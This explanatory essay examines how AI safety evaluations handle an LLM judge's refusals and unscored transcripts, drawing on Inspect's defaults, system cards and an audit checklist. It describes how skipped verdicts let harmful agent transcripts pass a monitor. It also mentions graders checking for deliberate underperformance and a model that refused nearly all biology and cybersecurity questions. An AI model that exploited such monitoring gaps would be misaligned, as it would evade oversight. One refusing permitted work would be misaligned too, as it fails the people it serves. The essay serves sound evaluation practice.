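The audit by Rao and Callison-Burch covers 24 papers on AI judges, from G-Eval and MT-Bench in 2023 to JUDGE-BENCH in 2025. Almost none of the teams presented their handling of non-verdicts as a deliberate choice. The MT-Bench team was clearer than most because it published the judge's agreement with people both with and without ties. The prompts in RAGAS, a tool for scoring answers based on retrieved documents, mention insufficient information, but its developers did not report results for such answers separately.

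The published audit table lists each paper's type of verdict and its statistics but has no column for non-verdicts, so readers can't tell from it how many teams dropped them and how many counted them as a valid label. The table also leans towards older work, with 14 of the 24 papers dating from 2023.

A single accuracy figure can leave out a lot about how a judge performs. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues used a judge to label replies from 20 models. The main text reports that the judge was 88% accurate on a hand-labelled sample of replies from two of them, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and leaves the details to an appendix. The 88% alone doesn't show which of its two labels the judge got wrong more often, or how accurate it was on the other 18 models.

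*RefusalBench* sets a better example in a side experiment where one judge wrongly labelled many long answers "non_responsive". The paper excluded that label from its count of refusals, stated that this departed from the main experiment's definition, and published the numbers under both definitions. Including the label inflated the refusal rates of models from companies other than Anthropic but did not change the direction of the findings. Most refusals by Anthropic's models came from the provider's filter and never reached the judge, which failed on fewer than 2% of those models' remaining replies.

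### What evaluation software does by default

Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats failures by the tested system and by the judge differently. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a tested model gets a zero if its output doesn't contain an answer in the required format. If a judge's reply contains no readable grade, Inspect marks the item "unscored", leaves it out of the average and doesn't ask the judge again. In UK AISI's example, one item is right, one is wrong, one hits a software error and one gets an unreadable grade. If the run continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5.

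This is a reasonable default for measuring the tested system, because a judge's failure doesn't make the system's answer wrong. Inspect also stores the numbers of scored and unscored items with each result. If all the judge's non-verdicts in the running example were unreadable grades, Inspect would report that the agent passed 842 of 940 transcripts, or 89.6%, with 60 unscored. But a paper that gives only the percentage omits the unscored count.

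Evaluators often run each item several times and average the results, which can hide missing verdicts even from a count of unscored items. If one run gets a pass and another gets no verdict, Inspect by default gives the item a full pass and counts it as scored. An agent could behave well in the first run, cause damage in the second, and still get a perfect score because the judge refused to read the second. With three runs per item, a judge that skipped half of all runs at random would leave only one item in eight unscored. The evaluator should therefore count non-verdicts in the records of individual runs, which Inspect keeps.

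In Inspect, the standard failure reason "refusal" means that the tested model refused. If the judge returns no usable grade, Inspect records "grader_failed", which could cover both a refusal written in ordinary text and a garbled reply. Inspect keeps the judge's reply, so the evaluator can tell the two apart afterwards. If the judge's provider returns an error instead, a retry can rerun the tested model as well as the judge, producing a new answer. Retrying until the judge succeeds would therefore favour answers that the judge can grade without an error.

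Another default applies to panels of judges. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the reference page for Inspect's scoring functions, describes a rule that more than half of the panel must return the same grade. If one of three judges refuses and the other two disagree, the item is unscored. Under the previous default, the item would have received the grade of whichever of those two judges came first in the list. An evaluator who updated Inspect could therefore see more unscored items even if the judges hadn't changed.

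Petri uses a judge to score transcripts from audits of AI models, and its *Scorers* page lists a default of three retries for the alignment judge. A team that moved from Inspect to Petri might see fewer missing verdicts because its judge got more attempts. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator sorts failures into categories such as timeouts, empty responses and refusals, but these seem to describe the tested model's responses rather than the judge's. It finds refusals by searching for "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", so if it were used on a judge's explanations, it would make the errors typical of phrase searches.

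### System cards and government evaluations

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and safety tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main measure on the challenging prompts benchmark is the share of responses that comply with the company's safety policies. OpenAI warns that its graders and data sets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare these scores with those in older cards. The card's discussion of this benchmark does not mention responses that the grader failed to score.

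OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behaviour could plausibly explain the drop, but the number of flags would also fall if the monitor gave fewer verdicts on Astra's harmful transcripts. The card's summary reports only the flag comparison. Coverage figures for both models would help readers judge how likely the second explanation is.

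Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a similar case from Anthropic's system card for that model. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for refusals, deliberate underperformance and anything else concerning. A researcher then followed up by hand on transcripts whose scores passed certain thresholds. A transcript with no score could not pass a threshold, and the quoted passage doesn't state whether any transcripts lacked scores. Sonnet 4.5 is the judge that refused about a quarter of its calls on COVID-19 passages, though Anthropic may run its own judges without the filters that outside customers face.

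Government guidance is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST, the US standards agency, took comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026. In July, NAAIMES (2026), the international network that ran the ten-language testing exercise, published a best-practice document on automated evaluations. The network says organisations increasingly rely on these evaluations and often use an LLM to grade them.

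Evaluators already disclose more about refusals by the systems they test than about refusals by their judges. In an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3, NIST notes that the American closed models used for comparison ran with their safeguards off, to reduce refusals and measure their full abilities, whereas the public versions have them on. A team could likewise state in one sentence whether its judge ran behind a provider's filter.

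Publishing scores under two rules also has a precedent. When Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published one set of Fable's scores that included these fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also reported that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

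### A minimum report

Rao and Callison-Burch end their paper with a checklist of eleven practices. Three concern non-verdicts directly. Researchers should state how they handled non-verdicts in each number, publish how often they occur, and give coverage beside any score that excludes them. Researchers should also report the confusion matrix, the table of true labels against the judge's labels, or at least precision and recall. Other items concern agreement statistics. For example, five common correlation measures, including Pearson's and Spearman's, give the same number when there are only two labels, so reporting several of them adds no evidence.

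A safety evaluation needs a little more than this, and much of the checklist can wait. A minimum report would contain six things.

**Counts by cause.** The checklist asks for the rates of abstentions, ties and invalid outputs. It doesn't ask for refusals, but the evaluator should count them separately because they call for different remedies. She should also state whether the counts are of items or runs. Rao and Callison-Burch add that a change in the abstention rate is often the first visible sign of an unstable prompt or a shift in the data, so the counts are worth tracking over time.

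**An evaluation report should state coverage by group.** The checklist recommends checking whether abstentions correlate with difficulty, criterion type, prompt or judge. It does not mention true label, which is the most important split for safety because harmful items can go without verdicts while overall coverage stays high. Coverage by tested system and language shows whether a comparison is fair, and coverage by topic helps the evaluator find what triggers refusals.

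An evaluation report should state its scoring rule and its default rule, which determines whether a skipped transcript passes, stops or goes to a person. The scoring rule is a checklist item, and the default rule is added here because readers need it to tell whether the score describes the deployed system.

A report should state accuracy and recall with their denominators. Readers can use selective accuracy to decide how far to trust a verdict, and recall over all harmful items to see how much harm the judge catches. The checklist supports reporting both kinds of figure, but it doesn't list recall with skipped items in the denominator. The report should also state the false-alarm rate, because a judge can reach perfect recall by flagging every item.

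If the report gives a harm rate for a set with missing labels, it should also give either the range of rates possible given the missing labels or the result of having people label a random sample of the skipped items, though the checklist includes neither.

The report should also state **the judge's version, prompt and settings**, including retries, the provider's filter and the version of the evaluation software. In Inspect, the tested model may grade itself if the evaluator names no judge. A fallback like Fable's could also give a judge full coverage while some of its verdicts came from another model, so the evaluator should record which model answered each item.

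### The running example, reported

An evaluator who follows common practice would write that the judge is 94.7% accurate. Suppose that 45 of its 60 non-verdicts were refusals, 5 were abstentions and 10 were malformed replies, and that all 60 came from the 120 transcripts about hacking. She could instead write:

> The judge gave a verdict on 940 of 1,000 transcripts (94.0%): 60 of the 100 harmful ones and 880 of the 900 harmless ones. All transcripts are in English and come from one agent. The judge refused 45 transcripts (34 harmful), abstained on 5 (2 harmful) and returned unreadable replies on 10 (4 harmful). These 60 transcripts are all about hacking, and the judge gave a verdict on only 50% of the hacking transcripts. 94.7% of its verdicts were correct. It flagged 54 of the 100 harmful transcripts (95% interval 44% to 63%), which is 54 of the 60 harmful ones it gave a verdict on, and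 44 of the 900 harmless ones. The pipeline lets transcripts without a verdict pass. If it blocked them, it would stop 94 of the 100 harmful transcripts and 64 of the 900 harmless ones. The appendix gives the judge's model identifier, test dates and prompt. The provider's filter was on, and the software did not retry.

People had labelled every transcript, so this report needs no bounds on the harm rate. A team that follows the full checklist would add Cohen's kappa, which is 0.66 on the 940 transcripts that received a verdict and 0.53 on all 1,000 if "no verdict" counts as a third label.

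### Cost, small evaluations and missing labels

Rao and Callison-Burch argue that their checklist requires only counts that a validation already produces. The same is true of most of the minimum report, provided that the software saves the cause of each non-verdict when it occurs. Menezes and colleagues could correct eight old reports because their files still contained the judge's refusals. Follow-up labels cost money, but in the running example reviewers narrowed the range of possible harm rates from 6 points to 1.4 by reading only 30 transcripts.

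Small evaluations can't support precise rates. If a judge scores 4 of 6 prompts, the 95% interval for its coverage runs from about 30% to 90%. The count is still worth publishing because readers can then see that the average rests on four answers. With small groups, the evaluator should give counts instead of percentages and avoid splitting the data by topic and language at once. A count of zero skipped items needs the same caution, because a judge that answers all 20 harmful items in a pilot could still skip up to 14% of such items in general (a one-sided 95% limit).

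Without true labels, the evaluator can't report recall or coverage by label, but she can report everything else. If the running example's transcripts had no labels, she could write that the judge flagged 98, cleared 842 and skipped 60, so it would have flagged between 9.8% and 15.8% of them if it had answered every one. The harm rate could fall outside this range, because some of the verdicts are wrong. To estimate it, she would need people to label random samples of the flagged, cleared and skipped transcripts. The sample of cleared transcripts should probably be the largest, because if reviewers read only 100 of the 842, each harmful one they find adds more than eight to the estimated number of harmful transcripts.

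Reviewers sometimes disagree about what counts as harmful. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their checklist assumes reliable human labels, which is doubtful for subjective tasks, and that some disagreement between people is information about the item. A report should then state how often the reviewers disagreed, because a recall of 54% means less if they could not agree on which transcripts were harmful.

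### Should a safety claim require a minimum coverage?

Rao and Callison-Burch set no minimum for coverage, the share of transcripts that a judge scores. A judge could meet a fixed minimum, such as 95%, without scoring any harmful transcripts. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, it could skip all of them and still have 99% coverage. A fixed minimum would, however, be easy to check and hard for a company to argue with.

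A minimum coverage for harmful transcripts makes more sense, and the evaluator can calculate it from the claimed recall. If skipped transcripts pass, recall over all harmful transcripts equals coverage of harmful transcripts times recall on the answered ones. In the running example, that is 60% × 90%, or 54%. A team that claims to catch 80% of harmful transcripts with this judge would need to cover at least 80/90, or 89%, of them.

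The coverage needed to support a claim about how often an agent causes harm depends on how close the known rate is to the claimed limit. In the running example, coverage is 94% and the harm rate is between 6% and 12%, depending on how many of the skipped items were harmful. These results support a claim that the rate is below 15%, but not a claim that it is below 8%. A regulator or customer could therefore ask that a safety claim hold even if every skipped item was harmful, or that the company label enough of the skipped items to support it.

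This would also weaken the incentive that a fixed minimum creates. A team just below 95% could raise its coverage by rerunning the judge until it guessed, or by removing the option to abstain, but neither would make its agent safer. If people labeled the skipped transcripts instead, the judge's coverage would stay at 94%, but the labels could still support the claim.

If the pipeline blocks every skipped transcript, low coverage no longer lets harm through, but it can stop a lot of legitimate work. The team then needs to set a limit on false alarms and count blocked harmless transcripts toward it.
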